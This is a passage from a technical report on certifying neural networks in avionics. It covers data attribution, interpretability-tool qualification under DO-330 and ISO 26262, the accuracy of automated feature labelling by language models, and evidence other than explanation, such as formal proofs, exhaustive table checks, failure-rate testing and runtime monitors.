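Engineers can retrain the airport-sign classifier once without a batch of doubtful images to see how removing the batch affects every test image. Using MAGIC for 1,000 test images would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 trainings. Attribution is more useful when there are few outputs and many possible changes to the training data, because one calculation scores every training example for a given output. Engineers could use it to find which of 50 batches of images most affects a sign that the classifier keeps misreading, then retrain to confirm.

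Data attribution could also support the stability analysis under LM-11 by estimating which labelling errors would shift a critical output most. The evidence is better for removing data than for adding it, because Ilyas and Engstrom tested random removals. However, adding data, such as images of hail, is the more common change.

#### Investigating an incident

MAGIC is better suited to investigations than to any other use, because an investigation concerns one output of one network and investigators can use several times as much computation as training did. If a network falsely reported a runway over a car park, investigators could get the camera image from the recordings that EASA requires under EXP-09. If the manufacturer had kept the dataset, the starting weights and the order of the examples, they could then repeat the training run, check that it produced exactly the installed weights,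 and rank the training images by their influence on the false report.

If many of the top images contained painted markings, investigators could suspect that the markings caused the false report. They could test this by showing the network pictures of markings without runways, and by retraining it without the marked images to see whether the false report disappeared. Retraining would give stronger evidence of where the fault came from. Investigators could then use the documentary trace to identify the source of those images and any other networks trained on them.

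Investigators might not be able to complete this search for a pretrained network like the Stanford team's. If the reliance on markings came from pretraining, the manufacturer's own images would all have little influence, and investigators would need the pretraining dataset, which the manufacturer may never have had.

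## Qualifying the tools that produce the explanations

Investigators who suspect that training images flagged by an attribution tool caused a false runway report can retrain the network without them. If the tool flagged the wrong images, the false report will still appear. An applicant might instead use a tool's result in place of a test. For example, if an interpretability tool suggests that a runway detector relies on edges and stripes and ignores the surroundings, the applicant might test it over grass and drop the planned tests over snow and desert. If the tool missed a feature that responds to snow, nothing later in the project would reveal the mistake, so the authority needs evidence about the tool itself.

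Providing that evidence is called tool qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a EUROCAE and RTCA user group, summarises the rule. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a DO-178C process and nobody verifies its output. Compilers usually don't need it because engineers test the compiled code.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, a consultant's guide to the tool guidance, says the committee wanted to encourage tools at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. That comparison is hard to apply to interpretability because engineers have no manual way to find an unintended function in a network's weights, so the only baseline is the tests that the applicant wants to drop.

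### Aviation's criteria and levels

People often attribute the qualification criteria to DO-330, the tool document that accompanies DO-178C. In fact DO-178C itself contains them, in section 12.2, and DO-330 sets the objectives for each level of qualification. There are three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. The generator that turned the helicopter weight estimator's Scade model into C code is an example.
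- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification process and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the applicant claims credit only for the activity that the tool performs.

The criterion and the software's assurance level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL).

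| | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) uses the same levels in a table for converting older qualifications. TQL-1 is the strictest, with 76 objectives, and TQL-5 has 14. At TQL-5 the applicant treats the tool as a black box and needs no records of its development. At TQL-4, according to Pothon, the tool's requirements must describe all its functions, and someone must verify that the tool meets them.

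The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the applicant claims. For example, a proof tool falls under criterion 2 if its results are used to justify eliminating certain tests (Pothon, 2015, *Dissimilar tools*). DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and such a claim removes one of them.

### ISO 26262's tool confidence levels

Under the automotive standard, each use of a tool gets two ratings. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) is TD1, TD2 or TD3, for high, medium or lower confidence that the project would prevent or catch the tool's mistake. Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

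| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Level | Does the tool need qualification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

The definitions come from part 8 of ISO 26262, as summarised in Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* and Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* The numbering is the reverse of aviation's, since TCL1 requires nothing further and TQL-1 requires the most.

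Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a vendor's article, warns customers about claims that a tool has "achieved" a tool confidence level (TCL). The level depends on how a project uses the tool, so it can differ between projects. For tools at TCL2 or TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four qualification methods. Siemens prefers validating the tool directly over showing that its developers followed a safety standard, because people don't always follow their written process.

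### One interpretability tool, several uses

Neither set of rules was written with interpretability in mind, but applying them is fairly straightforward.

| Use | Aviation, at DAL C | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool suggests weaknesses. Engineers test each suggestion and drop no planned tests. | No qualification | TCL1 |
| The applicant files the tool's explanation as evidence, and nobody checks it. | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on what else would catch a mistake |
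| The tool's result justifies dropping tests. | Criterion 2, TQL-5 | TCL3, unless a remaining step would catch a mistake |
| The tool extracts a program, which then runs in place of the network. | Criterion 1, TQL-3, unless engineers verify the program as they would handwritten code | TCL1 if that verification is thorough, otherwise TCL2 or TCL3 |

The aviation column involves an analogy, because DO-178C's rule covers its own processes. Many tests of a trained model belong instead to learning assurance, for which ED-324 is still a draft. But EASA has stated the same principle for AI-based tools. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA says that tools used by approved organisations should pass through a risk-based filter specific to each aviation domain. A tool may not need qualification if somebody verifies its outputs "fully and independently". An organisation that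 relies on outputs in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper does not mention interpretability tools, but its wording fits them, since a language model that labels features is an AI-based tool.

More detailed rules are on the way. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list trustworthy AI tools as a topic for 2024 to 2027. The draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

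EASA's word "fully" is important. When a tool suggests that a detector relies on a painted marking, engineers can test the detector on pictures of markings, but they can't do this for a reliance the tool missed. If they test less because the tool found nothing, they have moved from the first row of the table to the third, possibly without noticing.

The required level is low, even for the third row. EASA will not initially accept learned components at DAL A or B, so an applicant who wants to drop tests needs only TQL-5, which has 14 objectives, none of them about how the tool was built. Those objectives are still difficult to meet, because the applicant has to state what the tool does, show that it does this in the setting where engineers use it, and show that this is enough for the credit claimed.

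### How automated interpretability works

People cannot label features by hand in a network that has millions of them, so researchers have handed the work to language models. OpenAI popularised the approach in 2023, when it used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older model GPT-2. The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. Record the inputs on which a feature is most active.
2. Show some of them to a language model and ask it to propose a short label, such as "rows of white stripes".
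3. Give the label, but not the activations, to a scorer, which is often another language model. The scorer predicts how active the feature will be on inputs that the labeller has not seen.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations. The score can be a correlation, or the share of inputs that the scorer sorted correctly into active and inactive.

A label's score depends on how researchers choose the test inputs. Suppose a feature labeled "rows of white stripes" is active on 1% of image patches, and a scorer using the label correctly sorts 90% of active patches and 90% of inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the label scores 90%. But among 10,000 ordinary patches, the scorer predicts activity on 90 of the 100 active patches and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the patches that fit the label activate the feature. A reviewer who relied on the label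 would usually be wrong when they expected the feature to fire.

A label also describes only when a feature is active, not how it affects the output. A stripe feature could be labelled perfectly and still have no influence on the corner estimate. Engineers have to establish the effect by removing or changing the feature, as in the circuit tests.

Agents automate that part too. A language model with tools for running the network proposes which components form a circuit, ablates them, and revises its proposal based on the result. The agent does much of the work that took Gao and colleagues about a day per circuit, and it makes the choices that Mahale found analysts disagree on.

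#### How accurate the results are

The accuracy of automated descriptions depends heavily on the network and on how strict the check is. The weight-by-weight study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) is a good test because a language model wrote every rule. For the ordinary pretrained model, the pass rate was 12% on the text used to write the rules and 0.4% on new text, so a tool vendor who reported only the first figure would overstate the result thirtyfold.

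Language models that read whole networks had equally uneven results in the 2026 tests by Goworek and colleagues. They recovered the Breakout program perfectly, but GPT-6 Astra never found the trigger in the poisoned language model, a task much closer to a search for unintended function.

#### What 95% would leave

Suppose a future pipeline labels 95% of features correctly, far better than these figures suggest for trained networks. The Stanford team's dictionary for the runway network has 512 atoms, so

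512 × 0.05 = 25.6

About 26 labels would be wrong. Many of these errors might be harmless, such as the label "concrete" on an atom for asphalt. But the label "threshold stripes" on an atom that responds to painted markings would hide what a reviewer needs to see.

The team's monitor uses about 34 atoms. If each label has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 34 are right is 0.95³⁴, or 17%. A reviewer who used the labels to approve the monitor would therefore probably be relying on at least one wrong label.

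Spot checks show roughly how often the labels are wrong, but they don't identify most of the wrong ones. If engineers check 60 labels chosen at random, they will almost certainly find an error, but on average they will find only three of the 26 errors, and the other 23 will stay in the file.

For a network this small, they could check all 512. At ten minutes each, that takes about 85 hours, which may well be less work than qualifying the labeller. It would also meet EASA's condition if the checkers look at more than the examples the labeller saw and intervene on the features. At the same rate, checking the 10 million features of the largest transcoder that Anthropic trained for its 18-layer test model would take more than 1.6 million hours.

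### What qualification would need

#### Stated requirements

Every level of qualification starts with tool operational requirements, which state what the user needs the tool to do. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that checks programs for errors, describes what DO-330 would require for that tool. This includes a document stating the tool's intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and control over which version engineers use.

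A requirement that a tool "explains the network" is too vague to test. A testable one might read: "For a vision transformer of at most 25 million parameters, the tool shall list every feature whose removal moves a corner estimate by more than two pixels on any image in the test set." Engineers could check the listed features by removing them. Showing that the list is complete would be harder, and without that the tool could aid engineers but not justify dropping tests.

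#### Tests with known answers

To test for omissions, engineers need networks whose mechanism they already know. Researchers have built some:

- Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a small program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program is the correct answer.
- InterpBench, from 2024, provides transformers that researchers trained so that a chosen circuit produces the output. Their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks.
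- Language models can now write weights for a specified design, as in the Breakout network, and such networks could serve as further test cases.
- Artificial activations with known features, like those that researchers used on sparse autoencoders, test one stage of a tool alone.

The autoencoder results show why such tests matter, since only the known answers revealed how many features the autoencoders had missed.

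Passing these tests would not be enough, because DO-330 expects engineers to verify a tool in an environment that represents the one where they will use it. A transformer that Tracr compiled to sort a list poorly represents a trained network that finds runways, since its mechanism has no leftover structure from training. A tool could find every circuit in Tracr's networks and still miss a trained network's feature that shares its neurons with ten others.

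Applicants could get closer by planting faults in realistic networks. They could train runway detectors on images in which a particular marking always accompanies a runway, confirm by testing that each detector has learned to rely on it, and check whether the tool identifies the marking. If the tool succeeds on 59 detectors out of 59, the applicant can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of such faults. Training 59 small networks is feasible. But the figure applies only to faults like the planted ones, and applicants can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. An authority could improve the test by choosing the faults itself and keeping them secret.

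#### Error rates and repeatability

Nobody knows every feature in the network that will fly, so engineers can measure only one of the tool's two error rates. They can test each reported feature by removing it and count the false reports, but estimating how many features the tool missed requires planted faults or some other source of truth. A single accuracy figure in the qualification file would not show which kind of error the tool makes, and the difference matters because false reports waste engineers' time while missed features leave unintended functions in the aircraft.

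Repeatability should be easier to achieve. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can produce different labels. If 10% of labels changed in meaning between runs, about 51 of the 512 would depend on which run the applicant submitted. Developers can get the same answer each time by fixing the random seed, but they won't learn whether another seed would have given a different one. A sensible requirement would be to run the tool many times and report how often the conclusions agree, much as Mahale proposes for circuits.

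Qualification also depends on the tool's version. *ESBMC* calls the tension between rapid development and DO-330's control of versions "acute", because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require requalification. Interpretability tools change at least as fast. An applicant that uses the labelling model through a vendor's online service may be unable to keep the version it qualified, so it would probably need a fixed copy of the weights. Siemens raises the same issue for cars, where vendors sometimes claim that a certificate covers all future versions.

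#### Building up a record

Pothon describes how an applicant can use service history to qualify a tool in stages. The applicant first qualifies the tool under criterion 3, keeps doing all the other verification, and records what happens. If the record shows that some other activity never finds an error, the applicant can propose dropping that activity and moving the tool to criterion 2.

This suits interpretability well, because it produces evidence on real projects while the ordinary tests are still in place. But the record contains only errors that somebody found, so it would look perfect even if both the tool and the tests had missed the painted marking on five projects.

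### When the explainer is an unexplained network

A language model that labels the features of a runway detector is also a trained network, far larger than the detector, and no requirement traces to its weights. Explaining the language model before using it would require another tool, which would also need to be explained.

DO-330 deals with a similar regress in ordinary tools. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), a tool used to develop or verify a second tool may need qualification if the second tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4 and nobody verifies the first tool's output. If the first tool can miss errors but not introduce them, it needs TQL-5. If the second tool is at TQL-5, the first needs no qualification. The chain therefore ends at a tool that engineers have tested as a black box against stated requirements.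 DO-178C likewise accepts human reviewers, although nobody can trace their judgement to a specification.

An unexplained labeller is therefore no obstacle in principle at TQL-5. It becomes one at TQL-4, which an applicant would need to drop tests at DAL A or B, because nobody can write requirements that describe all the functions of a language model. Pothon suggests that an applicant might qualify two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4, though he presents this as his own view and says that experts could not agree on it. He is firmer that two unqualified tools earn no credit together, because neither earns any alone.

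Dissimilar tools must also avoid a common cause of error, for instance by having separate developers or using different technical approaches. Two language models trained on much the same text may not meet this requirement. If one model proposes the label "threshold stripes" and a similar model scores it, both may treat the phrase as including pedestrian crossings. The label then scores well but misleads a human reviewer who reads it more narrowly.

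#### Checks that don't depend on the explainer

A better approach is to let any tool propose an explanation and have a simpler tool check it. DO-330 already allows a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. For a feature label, the checker could be a short script that removes the feature, runs the detector and measures how far the predicted corners move. Engineers can trace that script like any other code, and its result does not depend on how the label was produced.

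Proofs are the clearest case. The program Gross and colleagues use to compute an accuracy bound gives a valid result for any weights. If a language model suggested a wrong explanation of the mechanism, the bound would be weak but still valid. Similarly, the solver's check of the Pong tree was valid even though nobody had explained the network the tree came from.

But the checks have to cover everything the applicant claims. A script can confirm that each listed feature matters. To confirm that nothing else does, it would have to show that the detector behaves the same with everything outside the list removed, on every kind of image in the ODD. Running this check on a finite set of images is another test, and like the existing tests it can miss the effect of markings that the images don't contain. The reply to the regress therefore works only for what the explainer reports. To rule out reliance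 on anything else, applicants need either a bound like that of Gross and colleagues, which is currently out of reach for a runway detector, or the tests they hoped to drop.

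## Whether certification needs an explanation at all

An applicant who can't qualify an interpretability tool to rule out hidden behaviour still has to run the planned tests. They could reasonably ask whether those tests, together with other evidence that doesn't depend on understanding the network, would be enough.

### The argument that explanation comes first

The case against has three premises:

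1. Certification must exclude unintended function, or at least any that could endanger the aircraft.
2. Testing cannot exclude it, because nobody can test every input.
3. Only a design that people can read can exclude it.

If all three are true, an authority can't approve a network until somebody has explained it.

The argument's supporters put it less bluntly. Vidot and colleagues supply most of the first two premises, noting that European rules require an avionic system to perform its intended function safely in all foreseeable conditions, and that training can introduce behaviour that the usual development activities neither measure nor prevent. They expect authorities to ask for explainability "when required by the safety level" of the function, and say it adds confidence. The research project behind DEEL's *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) made explainability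 one of its objectives, alongside robustness. This shows industrial interest but does not make explainability a condition of approval.

The best defence of the third premise is *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), by the philosophers Kästner and Crook. They argue that engineers need to know how a complex network's parts work together to anticipate its response to new situations, because they can't test it exhaustively. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

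Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness. That is probably true of tests that use ordinary photographs, but anyone who thinks of the label can test it in a minute. Knowing about the neurons gives testers a reason to try other labels. Kästner and Crook call this kind of understanding a necessary complement to testing. They accept that it may not be worthwhile outside high-stakes uses, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes enough. But an abstract description could leave out an unintended function.

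### What certification excludes at each level

Certification requires a less thorough search for unintended function at lower assurance levels. At DAL D, DO-178C does not call for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the leftover `maint_mode` line could go unnoticed. Authorities accept this because a failure at that level does little harm. Requiring an explained network at DAL D would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than handwritten code.

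The clearest real case is the FAA's agreement on the cruising-altitude function, which is also at DAL D. The agreement settles how to show compliance but does not approve an aircraft with the function installed.

The evidence for DAL C is thinner. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites the runway sign classifier as an indication that conventional assurance can accommodate learned components up to that level. But the classifier was a research demonstration that combined two DAL D networks.

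### Proving properties of a network nobody understands

Engineers can prove properties of a network without knowing what its parts are for. For example, a single unit with weights of 0.83 and 1.27 and a bias of −1.6 computes the gear warning. To prove that the warning never sounds when the gear is down (x₂ = 0), engineers can use the fact that x₁ is at most 1. The unit's sum is then at most 0.83 − 1.6 = −0.77, so the unit outputs zero. The proof uses the weights, but nobody has to recognise that the unit computes `and`.

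In 2017, Katz and colleagues did this for networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes inputs such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores possible advisories, such as turning left or right. Their program, Reluplex, takes a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then searches for an input in the range that breaks the condition. If none exists, the condition holds for every input in the range.

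The search is hard because each unit either outputs zero or passes on its sum, which allows 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex has to rule out most of them without examining each one. Vidot and colleagues report that Reluplex ran out of time on two of ten properties. The longest proof took almost five days and the shortest less than eight minutes.

These proofs cover far more inputs than any test campaign could. But they rule out only behavior that the ten properties forbid, so an unintended function could still affect any output the properties leave unconstrained. Ruling out unintended functions completely would require specifying the correct output for every input.

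#### How large a network can be

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the limit for exact proofs at a few thousand neurons. Vidot and colleagues list methods applied to networks with over a million parameters, and in one case over 138 million. The two accounts differ mainly because the larger networks come from work on local robustness, which checks only whether a network keeps the same answer when one particular image changes slightly. Some of these methods also gain speed by giving up completeness, which means they can fail to prove a true property, though they never prove a false one. The method applied to the largest network checks a chosen set of discrete changes to the image.

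Engineers can state local robustness for a runway detector without defining a runway. A proof could show that camera noise up to a stated size never changes the detector's answer for a given image in the dataset. But such proofs would not cover a car park with a painted marking, because it is not a slightly altered version of any image in the dataset.

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues explain why broader proofs are impractical for networks that process camera images. Working at Xwing, a company developing automated flight, they wanted to verify that a network for detecting other aircraft performs well in any weather, but found this requirement difficult or impossible to state formally. An earlier team had fully verified a vision network, but only with a complete model of the world and of how the camera forms an image, which Gariel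 and colleagues considered impractical for their aircraft detector.

### Checking every entry in a table

For some functions, engineers already have the right output for every input they consider. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, is based on a table of scores for each possible advisory in each situation. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory, so developers train networks to reproduce the table in less space.

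A Safety Net combines such a network with a small table of corrections. Christensen and colleagues, mostly from the German Aerospace Center, built them as follows:

1. Train a network on every entry in the large table.
2. Run the network on every entry and find the ones it gets wrong.
3. Store the correct advisory for those entries in a small table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry and look it up in the small table. Use the network only if the entry is not there.

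They used simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. The number of stored corrections below is calculated from their other figures.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
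| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Here testing does exclude unintended function, because the engineers test every entry. If a network had learned something bizarre, it would give wrong advisories for some entries, and the small table would override them. Training and testing on the same data is normally a serious mistake, but it does no harm when there are no other entries. Christensen and colleagues point out that even their worst network would be acceptable, though it would need a larger table of corrections. An explanation of the network would add nothing to the evidence that its advisories match the original table.

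The guarantee applies only to the entries. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced over 360°, rounding can be off by up to 4.5°, or about 1,600 ft sideways at a distance of 20,000 ft. The original systems avoid this by interpolating between entries. Engineers can trace the rounding rule like any other code, but they need a separate argument that rounding is safe. Damour and colleagues had earlier proved agreement over whole regions between entries, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

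The method also depends on the accuracy and size of the large table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system, about 22,000 times as many as one of their turning networks covers.

Current regulation does not yet make allowance for this kind of evidence. Christensen and colleagues match their method to several of EASA's learning assurance objectives, including one that requires limits on how much worse a model may do on new data. The network meets no new entries, so that gap is zero. But a wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic, and EASA's initial limit of DAL C would exclude any function at a higher level, however complete the check. At DAL C, an applicant would still have to choose explanation methods under EXP-03, even though someone had already checked every output the network is permitted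 to give.

A runway detector can't use this method. The number of possible 224 by 224 colour images with 256 levels for each colour has over 360,000 digits, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them.

### Counting failures

Testing can also put an upper bound on how often a network fails, even if it can't show that the network never does. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. After t hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/t.

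| Severity of failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours needed with no failures | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (DAL D) | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major (DAL C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous (DAL B) | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic (DAL A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

The table simplifies by using the limit for the whole failure as the software's target, but it still shows why direct measurement is possible at DAL C and infeasible at DAL A. A single failure during testing raises the requirement at DAL C from 300,000 hours to about 470,000. Retraining restarts the count because the earlier hours were accumulated with the old weights.

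This approach needs no specification of what a runway looks like. Engineers only have to recognise a failure afterwards, for instance by comparing the network's position estimate with a precise satellite fix. They can also let the network run on board without acting on its output while they collect the hours. But the flying in those hours has to resemble future use. If the car park with the painted marking is near an airport that the test fleet never visited, the 300,000 hours provide no evidence about it.

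#### Estimating rare failures from a model

Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and that a statistical tool check whether a network meets it. The tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to one input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each change. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a threshold. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs of the same kind.

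RoMA needs no access to the weights. Its estimates were within 1% of the true values on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, where another program can count the failures exactly. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact program took hours.

That agreement is weak evidence about very rare failures. On a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations above the mean, but the highest value in a sample of 1,000 changes would typically be only about three above it. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore depend on the assumed shape of the curve in a range where the tool had no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the values don't always follow a normal distribution, and that the result depends on how engineers choose the samples. RoMA also examines small changes to known inputs, so, like a proof of local robustness, it would not cover the marking in the car park.

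### A monitor and a conventional fallback

Engineers can instead accept that a network may be wrong and limit the consequences. Ordinary code checks each output, and the system switches to a conventional function if an output fails. Gariel and colleagues include monitoring of this general kind in their framework, with a separate step to test it. Nobody has to explain the network, but engineers do have to state which outputs are unsafe, and the conventional function has to take over in time.

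This works best when a network chooses among options that are all safe, as the cruising-altitude function does. Traceable code could reject any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling or outside the permitted range and keep the current altitude. An unintended function in the network could then waste fuel, but it could not send the aircraft to an altitude that the code forbids.

A network that reports a fact is harder to monitor, because a believable answer can still be wrong. Suppose a monitor accepted any helicopter weight estimate up to 400 kg below the operator's pessimistic total. If an error of 400 kg were always safe, the operator could subtract 400 kg from the total without a network. Otherwise, the monitor would let dangerous errors through. To do better, the monitor needs an independent measurement of the same quantity. A landing system has other navigation sources to compare against,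 and its fallback is to abandon the approach. A pedestrian detector that misses someone produces no output to check, so a monitor would need another sensor.

The benefit depends on how often the monitor misses an error. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of them, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. To show that miss rate with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test the monitor on about 30,000 dangerous errors without a miss. They would need to simulate these errors, and real ones might be harder to catch.

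### Explanation as one part of a safety case

Some safety researchers treat explanations as evidence for particular claims, a position between always requiring them for certification and never requiring them. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) first ask why a project needs interpretability, then give a pattern for arguing that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" for that purpose. The developer has to show that the method gives the right kind of explanation and matches the model closely enough, and that the right people get the explanation at the right time and place, in a format they can understand.

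Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two networks. The first turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians normally work through the same steps, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map. Ward and Habli accept this as interpretability for clinicians even though nobody has explained either network.

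A landing system could offer something similar by drawing the detected runway corners on the camera image. A pilot who saw them over a car park would know the network was wrong. That would be useful in flight, but it would not help an authority find the fault before approval.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, draw the line more sharply. Their example is a model that helps clinicians to decide when a patient can come off a ventilator. They separate three kinds of evidence:

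- Performance, such as the rates of false positives and false negatives.
- Technical validation, which shows that engineers built the software correctly and includes traceability from specification to implementation. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanation methods here.
- Clinical validation, which shows that the output makes medical sense. Here explanation methods can show clinicians which inputs mattered most and how far an input must change before the prediction does.

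They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. They exclude explanations from technical validation, but this does not necessarily rule out using interpretability to restore the trace. The traceability they describe covers the program that implements the model, which engineers can already trace, and they mainly considered methods such as SHAP, not circuits.

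They prefer a ranking of inputs to an extracted set of rules for clinical validation, because clinicians agree more easily on which factors matter than on rules. They cite evidence that a clinician may distrust an extracted rule even when it is 100% accurate on the test data. A reviewer who could read a network's logic might therefore still reject it, or disagree with another reviewer about it. Not having written rules is an advantage for certification, since reviewers then have no rules to object to.

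### Whether the demand exceeds what certifiers have had

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), a paper on using deep learning in clinical decisions, questions whether interpretability is necessary. It points out that the demand for explainable models assumes clinicians have enough technical expertise to examine them. Certification engineers would have the same difficulty interpreting an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes.

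A sceptic could also argue that authorities would be asking for something they have never had from conventional software or from pilots. Nobody tests conventional software for three billion hours either. Authorities accept traces, reviews and coverage instead. But a trace doesn't prove that a line of code is harmless and, as Rushby noted, little research connects such evidence to a low failure rate. Authorities also license pilots on examinations and flight tests, without any description of how a pilot recognises a runway.

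The comparison with pilots is weaker than it looks. Examiners know from long experience how people see and what confuses them, so they can infer a lot from a short test. They have no such experience with a new network, which may fail on images that no person would find difficult.

The comparison with software is better, but it supports only part of the sceptic's conclusion. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Engineers could read that software's code, and nobody knows how much this contributed to the record. Gariel and colleagues make the related point that a radar manufacturer can model each step of a detection from physics, whereas engineers can judge a neural network that processes camera images only by its overall performance.

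Certifiers can fairly require an applicant at levels A to C to account for every part of a neural network's design, because DO-178C already requires this for handwritten code. Requiring proof that the network contains no unintended function would be unfair, since conventional software has never had to meet that standard.

### Where the claim holds

Whether an authority needs an explanation therefore depends on the function and on the level.

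| What the network does | DAL D | DAL C | DAL A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a complete table, such as collision advisories | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, if the table is right and rounding is safe |
| Chooses among safe options, such as cruising altitudes | Not needed | Not needed, if traceable code checks the choice | Probably not needed, if the code that checks the choice meets the level |
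| Estimates a quantity from named readings, such as helicopter weight | Not needed | Probably not needed, if engineers can collect enough representative hours | Needed, unless an independent measurement can catch errors |
| Interprets images, such as finding a runway | Not needed | Disputed | Needed, unless independent sensors and a fallback can catch errors |

The entries for DAL A and B describe what the evidence could support, whatever EASA currently allows.

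Finding a runway at DAL C is the hardest case to settle. A fleet of 100 aircraft could collect 300,000 hours in a year, which is expensive but possible, and the result would be more direct evidence than any explanation available today. But it would not cover places and conditions the fleet had not encountered. Even an incomplete explanation could help there by suggesting what else to test.

At DAL A or B, a vision network with no independent check has no reference table, no formal specification and no prospect of enough test hours, so the three premises are hard to reject. But they show only that an authority would need an explanation. No current method can fully explain a runway detector, so for now the argument gives an authority a reason to refuse approval.
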